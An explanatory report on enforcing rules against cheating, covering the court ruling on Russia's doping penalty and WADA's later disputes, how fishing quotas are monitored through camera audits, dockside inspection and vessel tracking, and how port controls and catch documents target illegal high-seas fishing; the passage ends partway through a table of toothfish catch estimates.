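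The court reasoned that a penalty must be able to achieve its aim, must go no further than the aim requires, and must justify the burden it places on people. It also cited the need to "effect cultural change and encourage the next generation of Russian athletes", according to Firstpost's *Blow to clean athletes*. The arbitrators added that their leniency did not validate what the Russian authorities had done.

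Neutral status was a mild restriction in practice. Russia lost its flag and anthem at the Olympics and world championships until 16 December 2022, as Infobae's *Top story replay CAS upholds Olympics ban on Russia* (2021) reported. But athletes could wear the national colours, and the word "Russia" if the words "neutral athlete" were equally prominent. At the Tokyo Olympics, 335 Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee and won 71 medals. The winners heard Tchaikovsky instead of the anthem. St Petersburg hosted matches of the European football championship that summer because the order did not cover continental tournaments.

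The halving also mattered less than it seems. The two-year penalty covered the Tokyo and Beijing Olympics, the same two at which Russia could not have competed under its own flag if it had accepted the original four-year penalty in December 2019. A four-year penalty starting with the award would also have covered the 2024 Games in Paris.

Travis Tygart, head of the American anti-doping agency, called the award a "weak, watered-down outcome" in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on Russia CAS Appeal*. In the Russian Olympic Committee's *The most important result is that CAS did not support WADA*, the committee's president welcomed the court's refusal to hold all Russian athletes collectively responsible.

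### Why Russia got off lightly

Russia's dues to WADA, about $1.27 million in 2023 or roughly 2 per cent of the agency's current budget, are too small to explain much of the outcome. Sport depended more heavily on Russia's other spending and influence. Russia had spent about $50 billion on the Sochi Games, state companies sponsored international federations, and Russian businessmen led or financed several of them. The Olympic movement, which gets its income from such hosts and sponsors, also supplies half of WADA's budget and half of its board. No document shows that money decided the outcome, but WADA was asking sports bodies to punish a country they relied on for money.

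When the IOC left the 2016 decision on excluding Russia to the federations, it created a free-rider problem among them. Suppose that each federation that excludes Russia loses 5 units of sponsorship and viewers, but deters other governments from sponsoring doping, which is worth 1 unit to each of the 28 federations. If every federation excludes Russia, each comes out 23 ahead. But a federation that excludes Russia alone loses 5 and gains only 1, so it does better by leaving the exclusion to others. The Sports Integrity Initiative reported that in December 2016 McLaren complained of infighting among federations and anti-doping bodies, and found it hard to understand "why we are not all on the same team".

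Financial dependence on Russia did not always stop a sports federation from punishing it. The international athletics federation suspended Russia for more than seven years, even though it had taken sponsorship from a Russian state bank. The federation had its own reputation to repair, because its former president, Lamine Diack, had taken money to hide Russian doping cases. A French court convicted Diack in 2020.

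The strongest argument for leniency is that clean Russian athletes had no control over the FSB. The scheme had also destroyed much of the evidence that could have separated the innocent from the guilty. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russians whom the IOC had banned for doping at Sochi, because the evidence against each of them was insufficient. Excluding the whole team would have avoided the need for individual proof, but it would have punished people who had done nothing wrong. Neutral status spared them, but it also left Russia with most of the medals and television coverage that had made the scheme worthwhile.

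These causes applied in different years. In 2016 there was no agreed penalty and no single body with the power to impose one, so each organisation followed its own interests and principles. By 2020 WADA had a procedure and a court to enforce it, but the arbitrators still reduced the penalty, mainly to limit the harm to athletes.

### A standard for the enforcers

The procedure came from a compliance standard, in force since April 2018, that sets out what happens when a signatory breaks the Code. WADA audits the agency or federation and gives it time to correct any faults. If the faults remain, an independent committee can recommend penalties, which range from extra supervision to the loss of flags and hosting rights. The signatory can dispute the penalties before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where WADA must show that a breach is more likely than not. All other signatories must apply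 the court's decision, so a federation can no longer keep a powerful country's business by leaving the penalty to somebody else.

The standard holds agencies strictly liable, much as the Code holds athletes strictly liable. Governments do not sign the Code, so WADA can act against a government only through its national agency. RUSADA argued that it had no control over the investigators who held the Moscow data. The court held RUSADA liable anyway, because otherwise any state could obstruct WADA and leave its agency blameless.

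Strict liability puts pressure on an agency but gives it no power over its government. Yuriy Ganus, who became RUSADA's director in 2017, spoke openly about the failings of Russian sport and was reluctant to fight WADA's penalty. RUSADA's founders, the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees, dismissed him in August 2020, citing spending on taxis. Play the Game (2020), a Danish organisation that promotes ethics in sport, left open whether that was the real reason.

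WADA has since used the procedure against less powerful countries. In September 2025 it alleged that Kenya's anti-doping agency had failed to correct serious faults found in an audit sixteen months earlier. A revised standard takes effect in January 2027, according to WAKO Asia's *wada Approved 2027 Code and International Standards* (2026).

Another change in January addresses what happened at Sochi. A host country's anti-doping agency will no longer plan the tests at its own Olympics or choose which athletes to test. WADA's executive committee approved this unanimously despite opposition from the United States, which hosts the next Summer Games in Los Angeles in 2028 (Xinhua, *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, 2026).

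Cases against individuals have been slow, even with the data available. In April 2026 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that four Russian rowers had used steroids in the summer of 2014, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. The court banned three of them for two years and three months, starting in April 2021, so the bans had expired almost three years before the ruling. All four also lost their results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015.

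### The Rodchenkov Act

The United States adopted the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act in December 2020 because it did not want to rely on sports bodies alone. The Act makes it a crime to organise doping at major international competitions, including those abroad, if American athletes take part and the event has American sponsors or broadcasters. Coaches, doctors and officials face up to ten years in prison. Athletes are exempt because sports bodies can already ban them and prosecutors want them as witnesses.

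Prison is a more serious threat to an official than the loss of a flag, and American prosecutors, unlike WADA, can demand records and tap phones. But they have to catch the suspect. The first person they convicted, a therapist in Texas who had supplied drugs to the Nigerian sprinter Blessing Okagbare before the Tokyo Olympics, received three months in prison in 2024. A Russian minister would be safe at home but might be arrested on a trip to a country that extradites to the United States.

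WADA objected that one country should not police world sport, and that other governments might copy the Act for political ends. It also pointed out that the Act excludes America's professional leagues and college sport, which do not follow the Code.

### Russia's position in late 2026

RUSADA did not regain its status when the two-year penalty ended. An audit in September 2022 had found that Russian sports law conflicted with the Code, and WADA took this second dispute to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in late 2023 (eNCA, *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration*). RUSADA replied that it has no power to make laws (*Position of the Russian Anti-Doping Agency*).

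In June 2026 Putin signed amendments meant to bring Russian law into line with the WADA Code (Балакирев, *Антидопинговое законодательство в РФ приведено в соответствие с кодексом WADA*). Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, then predicted a settlement and said RUSADA could be reinstated by autumn, Vesti reported. WADA would first have to audit RUSADA. In September RUSADA's director said WADA's experts were unwilling to come to Russia because they feared for their safety. On 6 November WADA confirmed that RUSADA was still non-compliant (Teige, *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?*, 2026). Later that month WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said trust in RUSADA remained very low and that the International Testing Agency should test Russians as often as possible (Lenta.ru, *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе*, 2026).

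After 2022, many federations barred Russian athletes because of the invasion of Ukraine rather than doping. In October 2023 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee for absorbing sports bodies in occupied Ukrainian territory (Global News, *Russia at the Olympics?*). The Paralympic movement voted against keeping its suspension of Russia in September 2025, and the IOC provisionally lifted its own in July 2026 (Garvey, 2026, *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?*). Russian athletes are therefore returning to competition while their national anti-doping agency still fails to meet the Code.

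### The Chinese swimmers and trust in WADA

The case of 23 Chinese swimmers raised doubts about WADA itself. In January 2021 they tested positive for trimetazidine, a prescription drug that can improve endurance, and China's anti-doping agency blamed a contaminated hotel kitchen. Officials from the public security ministry had found traces of the drug in the kitchen, but nobody established how it had got there. Despite strict liability, the agency recorded no violation. WADA reviewed the file and did not appeal, and the swimmers remained eligible for the Tokyo Olympics, where some of them won medals.

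WADA says it lacked the evidence to win an appeal. The swimmers came from different parts of China but had stayed in the same hotel, and the amounts in their samples were tiny. Some tested positive, negative and positive again within days, which does not fit how the body clears a deliberate dose. WADA's scientists and outside lawyers concluded that they could not disprove contamination, and pandemic restrictions prevented a visit to the hotel. WADA also argued that it had no right to publish cases in which the national agency had found no violation.

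Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, reviewed the file in 2024. He found no favouritism towards China and judged the decision not to appeal reasonable, but noted that the Chinese agency had not followed the rules. His findings support WADA's reading of the evidence it had. They did not satisfy the critics, partly because WADA had chosen him and set the terms of the review. After the Moscow laboratory scandal, the critics were also unwilling to rely on evidence that a state's security officials had collected.

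The American government has protested by withholding its dues since 2024. It owes $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA could lose twice what a government withholds. The American share for 2026 is just under $4 million. Losing both that and the matching money would cost WADA about 15 per cent of that year's budget. WADA has already cut research grants. Russia has not paid either; it blames sanctions and says a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen its 2023 contribution.

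The United States has also lost influence by withholding money, because a country in arrears loses its government seats in WADA's governing bodies. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that a law signed in February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for the dues but releases it only after outside auditors have examined WADA. WADA rejected that condition. It has considered barring officials of countries that withhold dues from major events, which could affect American politicians at the 2028 Olympics in the United States, but its executive committee postponed the decision in March.

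It is fair to ask who checks WADA, and an outside audit could answer that. But if a government can obtain an audit by withholding its dues, others can use the same tactic to escape a penalty. WADA would be better protected from financial pressure by both the United States and Russia if governments paid several years of dues in advance into a fund that no single member could block.

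## Monitoring fishing quotas across many small vessels

A single fishery can have thousands of boats, many of them run by one or two people. New England's fishery for groundfish (cod, haddock, flounder and other species that live near the seabed) had nearly 3,400 boats in the late 2000s, according to the University of Maryland Center for Environmental Science's *Study*. Each skipper gains only a little by cheating, and many boats could not afford to carry an inspector. Regulators therefore rely heavily on skippers' own reports and look for cheap ways to check them. Checking is easier with a country's own boats than with foreign-flagged ones.

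### Dividing the catch and hiding part of it

Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock, and regulators use this to set a total allowable catch for the year. Suppose they allow 10,000 tonnes and divide it equally among 1,000 boats. A skipper who lands 11 tonnes instead of 10, and sells the fish at $3 a kilogram, gains $3,000 and adds 0.01 per cent to the total catch. If every skipper does the same, the fleet exceeds the limit by 10 per cent.

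| Way to cheat | Tool that can reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Landing fish without reporting them | Independent weighing at the dock | The boat may unload elsewhere |
| Recording a scarce species as a plentiful one | Dockside inspectors who identify the species | A dishonest buyer can falsify the records where nobody else checks |
| Throwing fish back without recording them | Observers or cameras on board | Observers are expensive and cameras have blind spots |
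| Fishing in a closed area | Satellite position reports | A position does not show what the boat caught |

Skippers also keep a logbook, which inspectors can compare with the other evidence. Oceana Canada's *Fisheries Rebuilding Success Indicators 2025* (2025) reports that 96.4 per cent of the Canadian stocks it covers are monitored with logbooks, and 83.5 per cent have at least some monitoring by observers or cameras at sea.

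Inspections on land cannot detect fish discarded at sea. A boat fishing for halibut also hooks rockfish, and if its skipper has no rockfish quota, throwing them back is cheaper than buying quota. Most of the rockfish die anyway. Skippers may also throw back small fish of the species they want, to save their quota for larger ones that sell for more.

### How British Columbia audits its skippers

British Columbia's hook-and-line fleet has about 200 active boats. Until 2006, each type of licence covered only certain species, and crews had to discard the rest. Inspectors checked what came ashore, but nobody had reliable figures for what died at sea. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) describes how the government ended this by telling the industry to account for its whole catch or lose the fishery. In return, the industry got individual transferable quotas, which are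 shares of the total catch that owners can lease or sell. A committee of fishers and officials spent two years designing the monitoring.

Each boat carries a satellite positioning receiver, winch sensors and cameras that film the gear coming in. For every haul, the skipper logs how many fish of each species came up and whether the crew kept them. The crew must keep all rockfish, because reviewers cannot tell some rockfish species apart on video. At the dock, an independent inspector weighs the catch by species and counts the fish of any quota species the boat was not targeting.

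A reviewer then watches footage of about 10 per cent of each trip's hauls, chosen at random, and compares the number of fish with the log. *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species* (Gravelle, 2015) gives the scoring rules. For fewer than 30 fish, a perfect match scores ten, a difference of seven to nine fish scores seven, and a difference of more than 15 scores zero. For larger numbers, the score depends on the percentage difference.

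If the log passes, it becomes the official record of what the boat caught at sea, including the hauls that nobody reviewed. If the scores are bad enough, the trip goes to a review board, which considers the boat's history. The board can accept the log after talking to the skipper, issue a warning, order a review of all the footage at the skipper's expense, or make the boat carry an observer on later trips. It can also recommend legal action.

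A skipper might log the fish correctly and then get rid of some before landing, for example by using them as bait. The inspector's count at the dock would then be lower than the number in the log.

### The chance of getting caught

If reviewers check 10 per cent of hauls, a skipper who misreports one haul has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who misreports 20 hauls has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of never being caught.

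This calculation assumes that the false hauls are spread over many trips. Trips in the 2008–09 season averaged about 20 hauls, of which reviewers would normally check two. A skipper who falsified all 20 hauls of one trip would certainly have a false one reviewed. Trips of up to 14 hauls have only one haul reviewed, so a single false haul in a trip of 14 has a 7 per cent chance of being selected. The difference must also be large enough to lower the score, and leaving out two fish lowers it by only one point.

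The campaign group Pacific Wild criticises reviewing only 10 per cent of the footage in the province's separate trawl fishery. A 10 per cent sample is good at finding skippers who cheat regularly, but it would miss nine out of ten cases in which a crew dumped fish once. This matters most for rare species, and Gravelle suggests that managers consider reviewing more footage for them.

The whole programme, including dockside inspection, cost about C$2.6 million a year in 2009, and the industry paid roughly three quarters of it. *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* (Stebbins, 2011) put the cost at about C$200 per day at sea, or 3 per cent of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the footage would raise this to about C$500, and replacing the audit with observers to about C$800.

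These figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty. The fleet totals in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Fisheries Monitoring Roadmap* imply that an average trip lasts about nine days. For a trip of that length, a full review would cost the skipper an extra C$2,700, and an observer on the next trip would cost C$5,400. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty for one false haul, counting both charges, is about C$810. Ten average yelloweye rockfish weigh about 30 kilograms, so hiding them would pay only if quota cost more than C$27 a kilogram. Hiding several hundred kilograms could pay at much lower quota prices, unless the board also took the skipper to court.

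### How accurate the logs turned out to be

The decline of yelloweye rockfish was a major reason for the reform. In 2008–09, reviewers watched 2,968 of the fleet's 24,916 hauls and counted 8,101 yelloweye, while skippers had logged 8,099 for the same hauls. Across the whole fleet, skippers logged 72,384 and dockside inspectors counted 72,152. Skippers could not know which hauls the reviewers would pick, so their other entries were probably about as accurate.

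Managers had worried that a skipper could leave 5 per cent of the fish out of the log, dump another 5 per cent before landing, and still pass both checks. The totals suggest that few did. Fishers on the design committee had predicted this, because they already found it hard to count accurately and would not risk failing the audit for a few extra fish.

The audit also depends on working cameras. In 2008–09 reviewers could not check any hauls on 6 per cent of trips, and a skipper might have learned to cause such failures deliberately. Gravelle examined 1,028 trips from 2011–12 and found six complete camera failures and 104 individual hauls that reviewers had to replace with others. These showed no obvious pattern of tampering, although the footage data for another 22 trips were missing from the government's database without explanation.

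Gravelle found a blind spot in one part of the fleet, where skippers logged many more discarded lingcod than reviewers saw, probably because crews brought the fish aboard and threw them back out of view. These skippers recorded the discards, but a dishonest skipper could use the same gap to hide them.

People close to the programme produced most of this evidence. Stanley worked for the government department that runs it and later supervised Gravelle's thesis, while McElderry and Stebbins worked for the contractor that reviews the footage. The numbers are detailed enough for others to check, but an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

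The fleet still uses the 10 per cent audit, as do two Australian fisheries, according to *Monitoring Initiatives Supporting Sustainable Fisheries*, a presentation by the same contractor, Archipelago Marine Research. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Groundfish Integrated Fisheries Management Plan* (2024) puts the chance that the main yelloweye stock is in its healthy range at 88 per cent. Good monitoring helps managers keep to a catch limit, but the health of the stock also depends on how high they set that limit.

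### When cheating pays: New England

King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, used a 2007 survey of fishers, managers, scientists and enforcement officers to estimate that 12 to 24 per cent of New England's groundfish catch was illegal, compared with 6 to 14 per cent in the 1980s. At the time of the survey, regulators mainly limited days at sea, net sizes and fishing areas, and most boats had no individual quotas.

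The gains from illegal fishing were five times the expected penalty, according to the Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009), a summary of the same research. By fishing illegally, the captain of a mid-sized trawler could add an average of $4,334 to a trip's profit. Enforcement officers thought the authorities detected 24 per cent of violations of American fishery law, while fishers thought they detected 42 per cent.

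The expected penalty therefore had to rise fivefold to make cheating unprofitable. If the officers' figure of 24 per cent is right, detecting every violation would have raised the expected penalty only about fourfold, so regulators would also have needed higher fines or more prosecutions.

Most fishers nevertheless seem to have obeyed the rules most of the time. Fishers estimated that 16 per cent of their colleagues routinely broke the law, while officers estimated 35 per cent. Both figures are opinions, and both groups have reasons to misstate them. King and Sutinen attribute compliance to moral obligation and pressure from other fishers, and warn that both weaken when people see violators go unpunished. They recommend severe penalties for the frequent offenders who take most of the illegal catch, including the loss of all fishing rights for some violations, and milder penalties for occasional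 offenders.

### The Carlos Rafael fraud

New England introduced catch shares for groundfish in 2010, which made it profitable to misreport which species a boat had caught. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fleets in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reported cod, sole and other fish with tight quotas as haddock or other plentiful species. Between 2012 and early 2016 he misreported about 355 tonnes of fish.

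Regulators compared captains' reports with those of the dealers who bought the fish. Rafael owned the dealer as well as the boats, so he could make the two reports agree. He was caught because he described the scheme to undercover tax agents posing as buyers for his business. In 2017 a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $200,000, and in 2019 he agreed to pay about $3 million more and leave commercial fishing permanently. British Columbia's rule that an independent inspector must attend every landing would have made such a fraud much harder.

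Rafael's false landing reports did harm beyond the stolen fish. The Conservation Law Foundation's *Rafael Victim Impact Statement* (2017) explains that government scientists use landing reports to estimate fish populations and recommend catch limits. Regulators had also divided the quota according to each boat's catches over ten years, which gave Rafael the largest share. Other fishers began to doubt that the division was fair. The criminal case covered only reports from 2012 onwards, so it did not establish that he had inflated his share.

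### Do individual quotas prevent collapse?

When a fleet shares a single catch limit, each crew has a reason to catch fish before the others do. An individual quota removes the need to race, and its value rises if the stock grows. Costello et al. (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether individual quotas protect fish, using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10 per cent of its previous maximum.

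By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, but the rate among the 121 with individual transferable quotas was about half the rate among the others. Governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for quotas, so Costello et al. also compared fisheries in similar ecosystems or with similar species, which reduced the difference from about 14 percentage points to about 7. Each year under quotas lowered the risk of collapse by roughly half a percentage point, enough to cancel the upward trend in other fisheries.

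Isaksen and Richter (2018) object in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* that this does not establish cause and effect. Fishers may accept quotas more readily when a fishery is doing well and there are profits to share. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of individual shares from the effect of capping the total catch. Catches are a poor measure of fish stocks, and several later studies that used stock estimates found little or no average effect.

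To address the first problem, Isaksen and Richter used the fact that some countries also adopt quotas for forests, water or pollution. A government that favours quotas generally is more likely to introduce them in fishing, whatever the state of its fish stocks. They found that individual quotas lowered the probability of collapse by around 7 to 8 per cent, but only after about a decade. The benefit was larger when owners could trade their quotas and the country protected property well. In the small sample with direct stock estimates, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

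Individual quotas therefore probably help, at least where governments can enforce them. But a working quota system also brings better monitoring, and these studies cannot separate the benefits of ownership from those of monitoring.

### Whether quota owners support enforcement

Suppose an illegal tonne earns a skipper $3,000 and costs the whole fishery $6,000 in future catches. A skipper who owns 5 per cent of the quota bears $300 of that loss, and so gains $2,700 by cheating. Without enforcement, only an owner with more than half of the quota would lose money by cheating. But if other boats take 500 illegal tonnes, the skipper with 5 per cent loses $150,000, and so has good reason to help pay for monitoring that covers everyone.

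British Columbia fits this logic, since fishers with quotas pay most of the audit's cost and helped design it. But they had also faced losing their fishery, so their support does not show what ownership alone would have achieved. Rafael cheated even though he held more groundfish quota than anyone else in New England. Isaksen and Richter also note that quota owners may lease their shares to working fishers. A fisher who leases quota for a season gains nothing from a higher quota price in ten years.

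### Community rules in small-scale fleets

Many small-scale fishers land their catch on scattered beaches, where an inspector for every boat would cost more than the fish are worth. Some communities police themselves instead. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied long-lived arrangements for sharing fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, and found several common features. The group knows who may use the resource and where, users or people answerable to them monitor it, and penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.

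A small first penalty shows the offender that someone noticed, without driving away a neighbour who made a mistake or had a bad year. It can also deter violations, because neighbours working the same water see far more than an occasional inspector does. If they notice eight violations in ten, any penalty above $125 outweighs a $100 gain on average.

Lobster fishers in Maine have long defended informal territories in this way. If someone sets traps in another harbour's area, local fishers may first tie a knot around a buoy as a warning. If the traps stay, they may open them and eventually cut them loose, although state law forbids interfering with another person's gear. The anthropologist James Acheson compared catches in the 1970s and found that fishers in the most strictly defended territories caught more and larger lobsters per trap than fishers in areas where harbours' territories overlapped.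 The strictly defended areas had fewer boats, and some had agreed limits on traps. The comparison supports keeping outsiders out and limiting traps, but it cannot show how much difference graduated penalties made.

Lobsters stay fairly close to one place, and the fishers know each other. Self-policing is harder when the fish migrate, when many strangers use the same water, or when outsiders have larger boats and no reason to fear local disapproval. British Columbia's review board applies graduated penalties in a larger fleet, but it relies on cameras rather than other fishers to monitor the boats.

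### Tracking Europe's small boats

The European Union is extending satellite or mobile-network tracking to previously exempt boats. World Fishing's *EC passes electronic monitoring law* reports that small-scale fleets got simpler reporting rules and up to four years to adapt. The timetable below draws on the European Parliament and Afloat's *New EU Fisheries Control Regulations from January 10th 2026 Published by SFPA*.

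| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | Every boat of 12 metres or more must carry a tracking system |
| 10 July 2027 | These boats must report their position every 30 minutes instead of every two hours |
| January 2028 | Tracking extends to boats under 12 metres, which may use a portable device |
| 31 December 2029 | Exemptions for some coastal boats under 9 metres end |

More frequent position reports make it harder to enter a closed area undetected. A boat travelling at 8 knots can go 8 nautical miles into the area and back out between reports if it reports every two hours, but only 2 miles if it reports every half hour. Tracking alone does not reveal discards, and the new law requires cameras only on some vessels of 18 metres or more.

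Cost is one reason to treat small boats differently. In British Columbia, the 55 to 60 licences for rockfish in sheltered inside waters together brought in about C$1 million a year, or roughly C$17,000 each. If monitoring cost C$200 a day, a boat that fished for 30 days would spend about a third of its C$17,000 on it. Observers cost far more, at $710 a day according to the Gulf of Maine Research Institute's *Exploring Electronic Monitoring for New England Groundfish Fishery* (2015), which adds that many captains consider inexperienced observers a safety risk on a crowded deck.

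Cameras avoid that risk but film people at work, sometimes on boats where they also sleep. Position records can reveal fishing grounds that a skipper has spent years finding. British Columbia's system limits the intrusion by pointing the cameras at the catch and recording while the gear is in use. Archipelago, which sells such systems, has software that crops faces out of the footage. The crab fleets of Washington and California do without video because their rules limit where boats fish and how much gear they use, and sensors can check both.

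## Flags of convenience, port controls and market bans in fishing

A country can put cameras on its own fishing boats and weigh their catch at the dock. But on the high seas, beyond any country's 200-mile zone, normally only the country that registers a ship (its flag state) may enforce fishing rules against it, and owners can choose where to register. Governments therefore try to stop illegal fishing at chokepoints, which are places, suppliers or services that a defector cannot easily avoid and to which others can refuse access. A fishing ship needs a port and a buyer, and usually also fuel, insurance and cargo ships.

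### How owners escape the rules

Groups of fishing states set catch limits for the high seas, but these limits bind only their members. An owner can avoid them by using a flag of convenience, which means registering the ship in a state that has little connection with the owner and exercises little control. Such flags also reduce taxes, insurance fees and labour costs, according to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026). Fishing under the flag of a non-member is often unregulated rather than illegal, but most estimates of illegal fishing include it.

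If a flag state starts to enforce the rules, the owner can change the ship's flag and name. Shell companies hide who profits. Ghana, for example, bans foreign ownership of trawlers under its flag, yet Chinese companies own many of them through local front companies. A study of 35,000 ships over a decade, described in Global Fishing Watch's *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*, found that 116 states were involved in changes of flag, but 20 of them accounted for about 80 per cent of cases.

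Fines have rarely been high enough to deter these owners. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fines would have had to rise 24-fold to make illegal fishing unprofitable, even if the authorities detected 20 per cent of it. With detection at 5 to 10 per cent, fines would have had to be 74 to 173 times higher.

The best-documented case is toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish of the Southern Ocean. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) compiled 147 reports of suspected poaching or support for it, involving 72 ships.

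| | 1995–1999 | 2000–2004 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 39 | 41 | 67 |
| Changes of name | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Changes of flag | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Most common flags | Argentina, Belize, Chile | Uruguay, Russia | Togo, Equatorial Guinea |

Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Russia belonged to CCAMLR, and members mostly deregistered ships that others had caught poaching. Owners then re-registered them in non-member states, increasingly ones whose governments were too weak to do much about the ships. More patrols in the last period may explain some of the extra name changes, but estimated poaching fell over the same years. Enforcement had driven out many opportunists and left a smaller group of owners who were harder to reach.

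### Refusing ships at the port

Port state measures are the checks and refusals a country applies to foreign vessels seeking to use its ports. They work whatever flag a ship flies, because a country controls its own ports. The Port State Measures Agreement, which took effect in June 2016, makes these checks compulsory for its parties.

Before a foreign ship enters port to unload fish, its captain must submit details of the ship, its fishing licences, the catch on board and any fish taken from other ships. The port state checks these against other records, including regional fishing organisations' blacklists. If it has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must refuse entry or admit the ship only to inspect it and take action. Ships in distress may still enter.

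Inspectors then examine the ship's papers, gear and hold. The port state must refuse to let the ship unload if it has no valid licence, or if the flag state, when asked, does not confirm within a reasonable time that the catch was legal. The ship also cannot refuel, resupply or get repairs there unless the crew's safety depends on it. The port state reports the result to the flag state, other countries concerned and regional organisations, so that the next port knows. In FAO's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2026), the parties call this exchange of information the backbone of the Agreement.

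The Agreement had 86 parties at its tenth anniversary in 2026, counting the European Union as one, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*. Equatorial Guinea, once a favourite flag of toothfish poachers, became the 85th in October 2025 (FAO, *Equatorial Guinea becomes Party to the PSMA*, 2025). FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* lists 85 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, but not Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia or Singapore. CCAMLR members had named Malaysia and Singapore as places where poachers landed toothfish.

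Another gap is that the Agreement covers only foreign ships. One monitoring group listed 972 larger vessels for illegal fishing between 2010 and 2022, and about a third of them flew China's flag. China joined the Agreement in 2025, but the Agreement does not require inspections when these ships land their catch in China. *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025) recommends that countries apply the same controls to their own fleets.

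The Agreement has made it harder to find a port outside the system. Between 2016 and 2021, the average distance that ships travelled to land fish in non-party countries nearly doubled, according to Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny domestic fishing fleets ports could help deter illegal fishing*. Longer trips take more fuel and time, but some ships were still using those ports. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) summarises a study of about 2 million port calls that also points to progress. The study ranks how exposed ports are to illegal fish, so it cannot show how much illegal fishing the Agreement prevented.

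### The Barents Sea before and after 2007

There is better evidence on the amount of illegally caught fish from the north-east Atlantic. Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea, and in the early 2000s trawlers were catching far more than the quotas allowed. Crews froze the fish at sea, which made illegal catches harder to detect when they reached foreign ports. At first Norway acted alone in refusing landings. The measures later became a joint scheme of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), according to *Trade Measures and the Combat of IUU Fishing* (Stokke, 2009). World Fishing reports that from 1 May 2007 members could not let a foreign ship land frozen fish until its flag state had given approval.

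The Office of the Auditor General of Norway reports that illegal catches of cod fell from an estimated 100,000 tonnes in 2005 to no detected cases in 2009. Norwegian officials put the figure for 2008 at 15,000 tonnes (FiskerForum's *Overfishing reduced by 84%*). These figures are uncertain because nobody weighed the illegal fish. Researchers estimated the total catch from inspections, satellite positions, and records of trips and transfers at sea (Aanes, Nedreaas and Ulvatn, *Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips*). For 2002 to 2008, this method added between 15,000 and 166,000 tonnes a year to the official landings, or 3 to 35 per cent.

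The Norwegian government considers the port rules a major factor in the decline. But Climate Diplomacy points out that Norway and Russia had also tightened other controls, including a ban on transferring fish to ships with flags of convenience. The port scheme also had an advantage that the toothfish fishery lacked, because Russia co-owned the cod and so had a reason to answer truthfully when a foreign port asked about a Russian-flagged ship.

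### Cargo ships, fuel and insurance

Fishing ships can stay away from port for months by refuelling at sea and passing their catch to refrigerated cargo ships. This weakens port controls but also creates another chokepoint, because there are far fewer of these cargo ships than fishing ships. *Who owns reefer vessels?* cites a study that identified 130 carriers as central to the world's network of transfers.

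NEAFC blacklisted transport ships as well as fishing ships, which it calls "the major breakthrough" against illegal redfish fishing in the Irminger Sea, between Iceland and Greenland. It says the measure practically ended the illegal fishing. Of the ships whose fate it lists, eight were scrapped and three sat in harbour for years, but three left the area and NEAFC lost track of five.

Insurers could also refuse ships that fish illegally. Le Billon and colleagues recommend cutting off these ships' insurance and fuel, but give no figures on how well this works. Losing insurance would not stop a ship the way losing fuel would, because it could still sail to ports that don't require insurance.

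### Following toothfish to the buyer

CCAMLR members adopted the world's first catch document scheme in 1999. When a ship lands toothfish, its flag state certifies the catch, and each later export needs a certificate that refers back to the first. If a trader buys 100 tonnes under one certificate, exports 60 and then tries to export another 50, the records would show that at least 10 tonnes came from elsewhere.

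The arithmetic works less well in practice. *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing* (Hosch 2016) explains that exporters may list several source certificates on one export document, which makes it hard to trace each batch. Smugglers can also declare the fish as another species. In 2015 a poaching ship landed toothfish in Thailand as grouper, which needs no certificate.

Estimates of illegal catches nevertheless fell sharply. *The illegal and unregulated fishery for toothfish in the Southern Ocean* (Agnew, 2000) put the illegal catch at four times the regulated catch in 1997. TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, used trade records to estimate a much higher illegal catch for 1999/2000 than CCAMLR did. Later figures come from World Fishing and COLTO, the association of legal toothfish companies.

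| Period | Estimated illegal catch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Four times the regulated catch | Agnew |
| 1999/2000 | 8,500 tonnes (CCAMLR) or 21,500 to 33,800 (trade records) | TRAFFIC |
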